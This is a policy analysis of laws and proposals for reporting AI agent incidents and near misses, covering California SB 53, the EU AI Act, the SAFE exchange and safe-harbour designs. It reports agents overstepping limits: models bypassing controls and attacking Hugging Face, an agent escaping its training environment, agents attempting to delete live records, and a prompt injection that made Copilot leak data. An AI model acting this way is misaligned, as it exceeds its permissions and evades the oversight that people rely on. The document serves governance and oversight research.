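Surveys, in which companies don't have to be named, suggest that far more companies have had problems with agents than have said so publicly. SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, reported in May 2025 that 80% of the technology professionals it surveyed said their companies' agents had taken unintended actions. SailPoint benefits when companies worry about this, "unintended actions" can include trivial ones, and agents have changed a lot since then. But the gap would still be large if the share were a tenth of what SailPoint reported.

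Incident databases don't make up for what companies leave undisclosed, because they depend on published reports. The AI Incident Database lists 12 reports on the Hugging Face attack, but it would have none on the payroll company's blocked deletion.

According to GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents breached, and government evaluators. For instance, independent researchers reconstructed the wiki episode from the site's edit history. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Neither independent research nor government testing would reveal the payroll company's near miss.

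A company may not know about its own near misses. OpenAI failed to notice many of its own cases for months, despite having specialists and the money to review billions of runs. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover everyone in the supply chain, and they want shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper.

The burst of disclosures after 21 July suggests another way to reach deployers. Suppose the maker of a database tool announced that agents using it sometimes delete the wrong records, and explained how to recognize this in the logs. Every deployer with that tool would know what to search for, and the deployers' customers would know what to ask. A company can easily avoid answering whether it has ever had a near miss, but it would find it harder to avoid saying whether it had checked for this problem and what it found.

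## What AI reporting rules require and whether they cover near misses

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves what to disclose in 2026. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require some disclosures, but these laws mainly apply to companies that train powerful models, and mainly after something terrible has happened. Other governments have done little about near misses either. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

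### California's four triggers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

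1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
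3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require harm, so it is the only one that could catch a near miss.

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard California's definition is to meet. OpenAI's models attacked another company without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct the law addresses. But the breach had no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests $1 billion of damage, so it could qualify only on the grounds of deception. The models did bypass OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could argue that bypassing a control isn't deception, and that the breach didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.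 Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

The payroll company's blocked deletion falls well outside these rules. The company has never trained a frontier model, so it has no duty to report anything. The developer of the model behind its agent has reporting duties, but a failed attempt to delete payroll records would not trigger them.

### What California does with a report

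A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Because the deadlines depend on discovery, a developer can avoid triggering them by not checking its logs. The law partly addresses this by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can fine them for not following these plans.

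The law allows fines of up to $1 million for larger frontier developers that fail to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for them.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could include near misses. OpenAI could have used one to report the agent that got onto the internet in May 2026, but the law can't make a company report a warning it didn't understand.

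Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. SB 53 doesn't make the reports legally privileged, so a plaintiff could still seek one in a lawsuit, and it doesn't give the company a safe harbour for what a report reveals. The exemption therefore removes only a small part of R, the expected loss from reporting in the reporting inequality.

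Employees get better protection than their employers. A frontier developer may not punish staff who work on critical safety risks for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If a worker shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

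An engineer at the payroll company gets none of this because they work for a deployer. California's general whistleblower law still applies, but it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and a blocked deletion may not break any law. The engineer could use the state's reporting form, which is open to the public, but the office has to review only the reports from developers.

### New York, Illinois and the laws that cover everyone

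New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta say they use essentially the same definition of an incident as California. The shorter deadline therefore makes little difference for events that fall outside that definition. New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

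Deployers do have some duties under older laws that are not specific to AI. Merken and Scarcella (2026) list the main ones in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and some healthcare and financial companies have further duties under federal law.

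If the payroll company's agent emailed everyone's bank details to a stranger, the company would probably have to tell the people affected, just as it would if an employee had done it. If the agent tries to delete records and fails, these laws don't apply because nobody's data has leaked.

Merken and Scarcella also describe a federal bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A rule like that could cover near misses at developers, but a payroll company that uses an AI agent probably wouldn't count as an AI company.

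### The EU's narrower definition and its duty on deployers

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The companies that supply them, which the Act calls providers, must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

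For both duties, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's 2021 proposal also included incidents that "might have led" to serious harm. The final law dropped those words, so its definition doesn't cover near misses.

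Fischer and Presta note that even the Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway, so nobody has had to decide whether the report was required.

The EU's fines are much larger than California's. A developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Authorities must protect trade secrets in the reports they receive. EU whistleblower rules protect workers who report breaches of the Act, including workers at deployers. For high-risk systems, national authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company reported its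 own violation, which is a weak version of the EPA's discount.

The rule closest to requiring near-miss reports is in Article 26, which covers deployers of high-risk systems. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, and then the authorities.

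Suppose the payroll company also uses an agent to screen its own job applicants. The agent tries to reject everyone who has taken parental leave, and the manager who approves rejections stops it. No applicant has lost anything, so this is probably not a serious incident. But if the company was following the provider's instructions, it now has reason to think that ordinary use of the agent threatens people's rights, and it would have to report that.

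The company would also have to switch the agent off, which gives it a strong incentive to conclude that there was no real risk. If the company had ignored the instructions, the duty might not apply, even though other deployers may be making the same mistake.

The company's original agent, which pays bills and manages databases, probably isn't high-risk, so the company wouldn't have to report the blocked deletion. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

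| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Hugging Face breach | Payroll company's blocked deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Disputed | Not covered |
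| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Immediately, or without undue delay for a risk | Not covered | Not covered, unless the agent is high-risk |

### The White House demand

After Anthropic told the US government about its visa applications in October 2026, the leaders of President Trump's AI task force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

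The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, not to a statute. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has described the September accord with AI executives as "morally binding". At its first official meeting a week later, the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules, but it assigned one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, to build a system through which AI labs would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

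The demand also doesn't define "incident." The Hugging Face breach would surely count, but a near miss might not. Read literally, "incidents involving their models" could include an accident at a customer's business, which the developer often can't see. The deployer can see it, but the task force addressed AI companies, and a payroll firm that uses an AI agent would have little reason to think the demand applied to it.

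An AI company may still take the demand seriously, because the government could retaliate in ways it hasn't specified, such as cancelling contracts. This risk raises S, the loss if a concealed event comes out. The task force also told Anthropic that it expected full transparency to the public and immediate help for anyone harmed. A company that reports therefore gives up confidentiality and may take on new costs, so the demand raises R as well.

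### What the federal practices ask

Under the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, companies should be able to stop an agent quickly when they detect an incident or near miss. They should also rehearse their reporting and open a channel for affected outsiders to contact them. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

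Deployers are not the main audience, but the NSA (2026) said in its announcement that the agencies "strongly encourage" all organisations using AI to adopt the practices. Deployers face no penalty for ignoring them and gain no new legal protection by following them. Because each company chooses its own criteria, the payroll company could adopt every practice and still class its blocked deletion as too minor to mention.

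California's SB 53 could make any federal guidance that covered near misses binding, but only on developers that chose to follow it. The law lets the state designate a federal document as an alternative to its own reporting rule if the document's standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the document would then break state law if it didn't meet those standards.

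### The case for a mandatory minimum

A duty to report adds a fine to S. In the earlier example, reporting cost the payroll company a net $400,000, while staying silent had an expected cost of $250,000 (a 5% chance of discovery times $5 million). A fine of $1 million, California's maximum, would raise the expected cost of silence by only $50,000. To change the decision, the fine would have to exceed $3 million, or $35 million if the chance of discovery were 1%.

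A modest fine works much better when someone audits agents' logs. If random audits raised the chance of discovery to 7%, a $1 million fine would be enough, because 7% of $6 million is $420,000. A legislature that wants near-miss reports from deployers should probably put more effort into audits than into the size of the fine.

A legal duty to report has other advantages that the arithmetic doesn't include. When reporting is voluntary, an honest company can look worse than a silent competitor. A duty reduces this problem because every company has to report. It also helps an engineer who wants to report persuade the legal department, since "the law requires it" is a stronger argument than "it would help other companies."

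*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a reporting rule that could cover near misses. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it.

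If OpenAI had claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet, the agent that reached it in May would have disproved the claim, even if it had harmed nobody. The government would have heard about it several weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI might still have failed to fix the underlying problem, but someone outside the company could have asked about it.

### Trivial filings, lawsuits and narrow readings

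The Frontier Model Forum's worry about overly broad triggers looks stronger when reporting rules also cover deployers. Suppose 10,000 deployers each had to report 60 near misses a year. Checking 600,000 reports for three hours each, at $100 an hour, would cost $180 million. If each deployer reported only its most serious near miss, the cost would be $3 million. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* likewise argues that too narrow a definition in the national security proposal would miss threats, while one that is too broad would create needless work.

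Existing thresholds would not help much in choosing which deployers to cover. SB 53 relies on computing power and revenue, but the payroll company could run a dangerous agent with little of either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds should follow from a policy's goals. For agent near misses, a better threshold might be what the agent has permission to do. This would cover an agent that can move large sums or delete live records, but not one that only drafts emails for a human to send.

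The litigation objection is harder to answer. A duty to report removes the company's choice, but most of R remains because clients can still leave and their lawyers can still ask for the report. A duty can even make things worse, because unless the legislature protects mandatory reports in the same law, they may lose their legal privilege, as in the Florida hospital case.

Companies may also read a reporting duty as narrowly as they can, and the Hugging Face breach shows how much latitude a definition can give them. If the duty depended on a company's own safety claims, the company could still limit what it had to report by wording those claims carefully. The payroll company would have to report the blocked attempt if it had claimed that its agent would never try to delete live records. It would not have to if it had claimed only that the agent *could not* delete them, because the failed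 attempt would support that claim. A cautious lawyer would choose the second wording or advise the company to claim as little as possible.

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, wants policymakers to tie cyber reporting rules to specific public purposes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from a May 2026 workshop, separates formal incident reports to a government body from the continuous sharing of safety knowledge for learning and prevention. Most near misses belong in the second category, where a grudging report written to meet a deadline is of limited use. An engineer at another company would learn more from a frank account of why an agent confused two databases, but fines do little to make companies more candid.

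## The Shared AI Findings Exchange and proposals for an AI safe harbour

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a group of technology companies formed eight days earlier, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a confidential channel for reporting problems with AI agents. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of incidents and near misses, look for controls that keep failing, and publish advice on fixing them. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft. The foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, published the draft as a request for comments. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments in early September.

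### What members would report

Most AI reporting laws leave out deployers, but SAFE would include them. The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members when it proposed SAFE, including Visa, Capital One and BlackRock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also lists Uber, Replit and Workday. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, so if one of their models causes a member's near miss, the company best placed to fix the problem would be outside the exchange.

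According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an agent that gets into somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would have to report even unintended incidents, including those where the company thought its agent was in a simulation, so the rule would cover Anthropic's test incidents.

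The draft also covers "certain near misses". If these are events that almost became one of the listed incidents, the payroll company's blocked deletion may not count, because the agent was working in the company's own database and exposed nothing confidential. A case where an agent nearly got into a supplier's system would fit much better.

Near misses may be the most useful thing SAFE could collect. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who points out that nobody publishes anything when an agent probes a boundary and fails. Krell adds that vulnerability disclosure doesn't suit agents, because there is no patch to issue when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have had. This is slightly too strong, since the company deploying the agent can correct its own permissions, but that wouldn't protect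 another company whose agent makes the same mistake.

The timetable below combines details from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
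| 90 days | Reports on its fixes |

### "They want to share"

SAFE offers no safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence a company preserves for the exchange. A company might have much of that evidence anyway, but SAFE would also have it describe, within four business days, what went wrong, when it may not know much yet.

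TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) points out that the reports would go to the alliance itself. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, objects that nobody in the proposal has NASA's role. He once reported himself to NASA for flying through the edge of controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He trusted NASA because it had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. The draft promises independent governance that no single vendor controls, but a payroll company would still want to know whether a competitor's staff could read its report.

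SAFE's backers expect companies to take part anyway, because people in cybersecurity already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios, "We see people wanting to get on board ..."

That may well be true of the people Nvidia has spoken to, but joining an alliance is much easier for a company than reporting its own failure. Threat information reveals much less about the company that shares it than a failure report does, yet sharing through the US government's automated system fell sharply even while the law protected it.

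The reporting inequality leads to a similar conclusion. The payroll company's $400,000 expected loss from reporting, calculated earlier, included $150,000 from departing customers. If SAFE kept the company's name secret forever, it could reduce that loss to $250,000. But an anonymous company can't receive public credit, so it would also lose the $50,000 benefit. Adding $50,000 to prepare the report, reporting would cost $300,000, compared with $250,000 for silence. Publishing a report after 30 days could still drive customers away.

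Membership might increase what a company loses if its silence is exposed, since a member that broke its promise to report would look worse than a company that never made one. In this example, the loss from exposure would have to rise from $5 million to more than $6 million for reporting to be cheaper than silence. If the chance of exposure were 1% instead of 5%, the loss would have to exceed $30 million.

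Some members have better reasons to report. A security company can learn from incidents and sell better products, and a deployer may readily report a near miss that was its supplier's fault. SAFE could therefore receive many reports but few in which companies admit their own mistakes.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, asked what SAFE could offer companies without granting them immunity. Accascina replied that it would at least offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". Such a record would mostly benefit the people who read the reports.

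### What makes a report checkable

Anyone who grants legal protection in return for a report will want a way to check that report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the 2025 framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, links the possible causes of an incident to the records that would reveal them. It groups the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from how people built the agent. In the blocked deletion, for example, the agent's standing instructions might not have warned it about live databases. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request or a tool that lists the live and test databases under similar names. A cognitive error is a visible mistake in carrying out the task, such as overlooking the word "live". The researchers use this term without assuming that agents think as people do.

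| Records | What they could show about the blocked deletion | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The engineer's request, what the agent read, its written reasoning, and every command and reply | The payroll company if it kept them, and perhaps the developer for a limited time |
| System documentation | The model version, the standing instructions, and recent changes to either | The developer for the model, the payroll company for its own instructions and software |
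| Information about tools | What the agent could do, whose login it used, and which errors came back | The payroll company and the database host |

Ezell and colleagues would include the model version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log in the report. The company would keep the complete log in case an investigator asked for it.

Investigators may need the complete log to find out why an attack worked. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. Public accounts explained the attack but not why it worked. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The logs and written reasoning would help investigators tell which, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

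Records held by different parties are harder to fake and easier to interpret. Flores gives the example of ROME, an Alibaba agent that got out of its training environment. The team first suspected an ordinary intrusion and traced the activity to the agent only by matching firewall timestamps to training records.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could also alter its logs to hide what it did, so the company should store the logs where the agent can't change them.

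### What keeping and checking the records costs

If each of the 50,000 tasks the payroll agent performs in a year leaves a one-megabyte log, the logs total 50 gigabytes, which costs a dollar or two a month to store. Storage costs more for a developer with millions of customers, or for agents that read large files. For the payroll company, the bigger problem is that the logs contain clients' bank details, which it must protect and may have to delete. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a fixed period, and longer if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work such as making purchases.

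Reviewing the logs costs more. Uber's system reconstructs what agents did in over 200,000 sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. It screens sessions efficiently and investigates likely threats in more depth. If people spent half an hour on every session at $100 an hour, the review would cost $10 million a day. Reviewing one session in 10,000 would cost $1,000 a day.

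The next table estimates the cost of confirming one report of a blocked deletion. The hours are invented, again at $100 each.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match the agent's log to the database host's record of the refused command | 2 hours | $200 |
| Read the full log and find out what the agent was supposed to do | 4 hours | $400 |
| Search older logs for similar attempts | 6 hours | $600 |
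| Repeat the task on a copy of the system | 12 hours, plus $300 of computing | $1,500 |
| Total | 24 hours | $2,700 |

The first two steps test whether the report is true, the search tests whether it is complete, and the repeats help show whether other companies should worry. The repeats can mislead, though, because an agent that makes the mistake 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 repeats without making it.

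Confirming the report costs $2,700, over 100 times what NASA spends on an aviation report, which it doesn't verify. An exchange could send out a useful warning marked "unconfirmed" and fully check the report only if the company claims legal protection. If 5 companies in 100 claimed it, checking their reports would cost $13,500, instead of $270,000 for all 100 companies.

### Checking a report without a name

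A checker can't match the agent's log to the database host's log without knowing which company filed the report, so removing the company's name too early makes the report nearly impossible to confirm. But keeping the names creates a list of companies' failures that a court might demand or a hacker might steal.

Removing the name may not be enough. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with standard categories, each broad enough to contain several reports. This is difficult for a small exchange, because 100 reports a year spread across ten industries and ten kinds of tool would average one report per combination. A competitor who knew which tools the payroll company used could easily guess which report it had filed. Broader categories would hide the company better but might also hide useful details, such as two databases having similar names.

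Publishing only totals has a weakness too, because competitors could file fake reports to work out what others had reported. If the exchange published a total only once it had five reports, a competitor could file four fake ones. A total would then appear only if someone else had also filed a report.

One solution is for the exchange to ask its questions first and remove the company's name afterwards, as NASA does. The company would keep the complete log and file a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the log. The exchange would give the company a dated receipt containing the fingerprint, then delete the company's name. If the company later needed protection, it could produce the receipt and the log, and a checker could confirm that they matched. The company could have falsified the log before filing the fingerprint, so the checker would still need the database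 host's records.

### Who would waive what

SAFE's members could promise not to use one another's reports in lawsuits, but that promise wouldn't bind regulators or anyone outside the alliance, so broader protection has to come from governments.

In its September brief, GovAI recommends combining mandatory near-miss reports with pilots of safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. It also recommends independent investigations of serious near misses, rules specifying the data that frontier developers must preserve, and checks that companies carry out their fixes. It bases its argument partly on a statement by California officials that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

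A reporting duty and protection from penalties could work well together, because the duty gets a report filed and the protection makes it safer to be frank. In a pilot, a regulator could decide which companies qualify and waive their penalty for the failure but keep the penalty for hiding it. A company might abuse this by quickly filing a vague report to secure protection before anyone understood how bad the event was. Protection should therefore cover only what the company discloses.

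The number of reports would be a poor measure of a pilot programme's success, just as it is a poor measure of safety in aviation or hospitals. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* points to better data on self-driving cars in California, which requires companies to report collisions and records the miles driven. A pilot programme for agents should record how many tasks the agents perform and audit a sample of logs. Better still, it could make a random half of the volunteers wait a year before joining and compare the two groups.

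Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a paper by Iskandar Haykel on three ways to deal with harm from AI agents. D'Souza, in *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI*, calls them the stick, the carrot and the net. The stick is ordinary liability with no waivers, under which courts decide who pays.

Safe harbour proposals would give companies immunity from liability if they take proactive governance measures. A regulator or court would presumably judge whether a company had done enough. A company could easily abuse this by writing impressive policies, ignoring them and still claiming immunity. D'Souza reports that current federal and state proposals might fail to secure meaningful governance in return for immunity. Immunity from liability for actual harm would also give the payroll company less reason to buy a backup.

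The net is a fund that pays victims quickly without asking who was at fault. In workers' compensation, the most familiar scheme of this kind, injured employees usually give up the right to sue their employer. A near miss has no victim to compensate, but a fund could still make reporting safer for companies. Lawyers can use an old near-miss report to help prove negligence, so the report would be much less useful to them if nobody had to prove it. In the payroll example, this could remove most of the $130,000 expected cost of lawsuits that use the report. But careless companies might leave the fund to pay for their accidents. The fund's managers could charge those companies more, but if they measured carelessness by counting near-miss reports, companies would stop filing them.

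A regulator could instead offer credit for good-faith reporting, which would waive part of a future penalty. Suppose the payroll company expects a 2% chance of a $1 million fine next year. A credit that halved the fine would be worth $10,000, much less than the $50,000 cost of preparing a report. The regulator would also have to judge whether each report was made in good faith, and a company expecting a penalty could collect credits by reporting trivial events.

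*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a narrower safe harbour for developers, covering liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. Threatening to keep the deposit would do little to make developers report near misses that nobody else can see. It would work better for duties that are easy to check, such as keeping logs and admitting auditors, though whoever held the money would need clear rules on when to return it.

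### Terms for a deployer's safe harbour

The following terms are one way to combine these ideas with the older schemes. Regulators could adopt some voluntarily, but the terms that limit courts and customers would need legislation.

1. Any organisation that runs an AI agent may report a control near miss, however dangerous it was. The scheme excludes incidents and anything the organisation did deliberately or recklessly.
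2. The organisation sends a one-page notice within four business days of discovering the event, and before a regulator, customer or journalist asks about it. A full report follows within 30 days.
3. Reports go to an independent body that has no power to punish anyone. When it has finished its questions, the body issues a dated receipt and deletes the organisation's name.
4. The organisation keeps the complete logs for two years, files a fingerprint of them and lets the body inspect them.
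5. It fixes the cause within 60 days, provides evidence of the fix, and warns the supplier of any model or tool involved.
6. Regulators may not penalise the organisation for the near miss. Courts may not use the report, or analysis written for it, as evidence, and customers may not sue over the act of reporting. Courts can still obtain the original logs, and the organisation remains liable for any harm its agent causes.
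7. Employees may send the notice themselves, and their employer may not punish them for it.
8. Two officials from different offices decide any dispute about protection. If they find that a report was late or outside the scheme, nobody may use it against the organisation. A knowingly false report or a missed fix ends the protection.

Suppose the payroll company's agent tries to delete a client's live records and fails only because an engineer forgot to give its account permission. An employee finds the refused command a week later, on a Tuesday, so the company has until the following Monday to send its notice. Nobody told the agent to delete the records or lost anything, and forgetting a permission isn't reckless. The company qualifies if it then gives the agent a separate login for test databases and warns the toolmaker about the confusing names.

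The expected loss from reporting might fall from $400,000 to $50,000. The remaining $50,000 consists of $30,000 for the risk that the company's name leaks and $20,000 for the risk that lawyers find the event in the logs. Preparing the report costs another $50,000, so reporting costs $100,000 in total if the company gets no public credit for it. The company reports because this is less than the $250,000 cost of staying silent.

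If the chance of exposure is only 1%, the expected cost of silence is $50,000 and the company still says nothing. Randomly auditing 2,000 of the agent's 50,000 tasks would raise the chance of being caught by about 4 percentage points, to about 5%. The expected cost of silence would then be back to roughly $250,000, provided that being caught by an auditor cost the company as much as public exposure.

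The scheme's biggest drawback is that the client never learns how close it came to losing its records. A legislature could require the company to tell the client, but then the company would again expect many of the losses that come from customers leaving. Publishing the lesson without names is probably the best compromise, because the client can at least ask its suppliers whether they have checked for the problem.

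If the agent had deleted the records and an engineer had restored them, the event would probably count as an incident and fall outside the scheme. If a manager had ignored two earlier attempts, the officials would have to decide whether that was reckless. If the company never made its fix and the agent deleted the records a year later, the client could sue for the full damage and use the logs and the original report as evidence.
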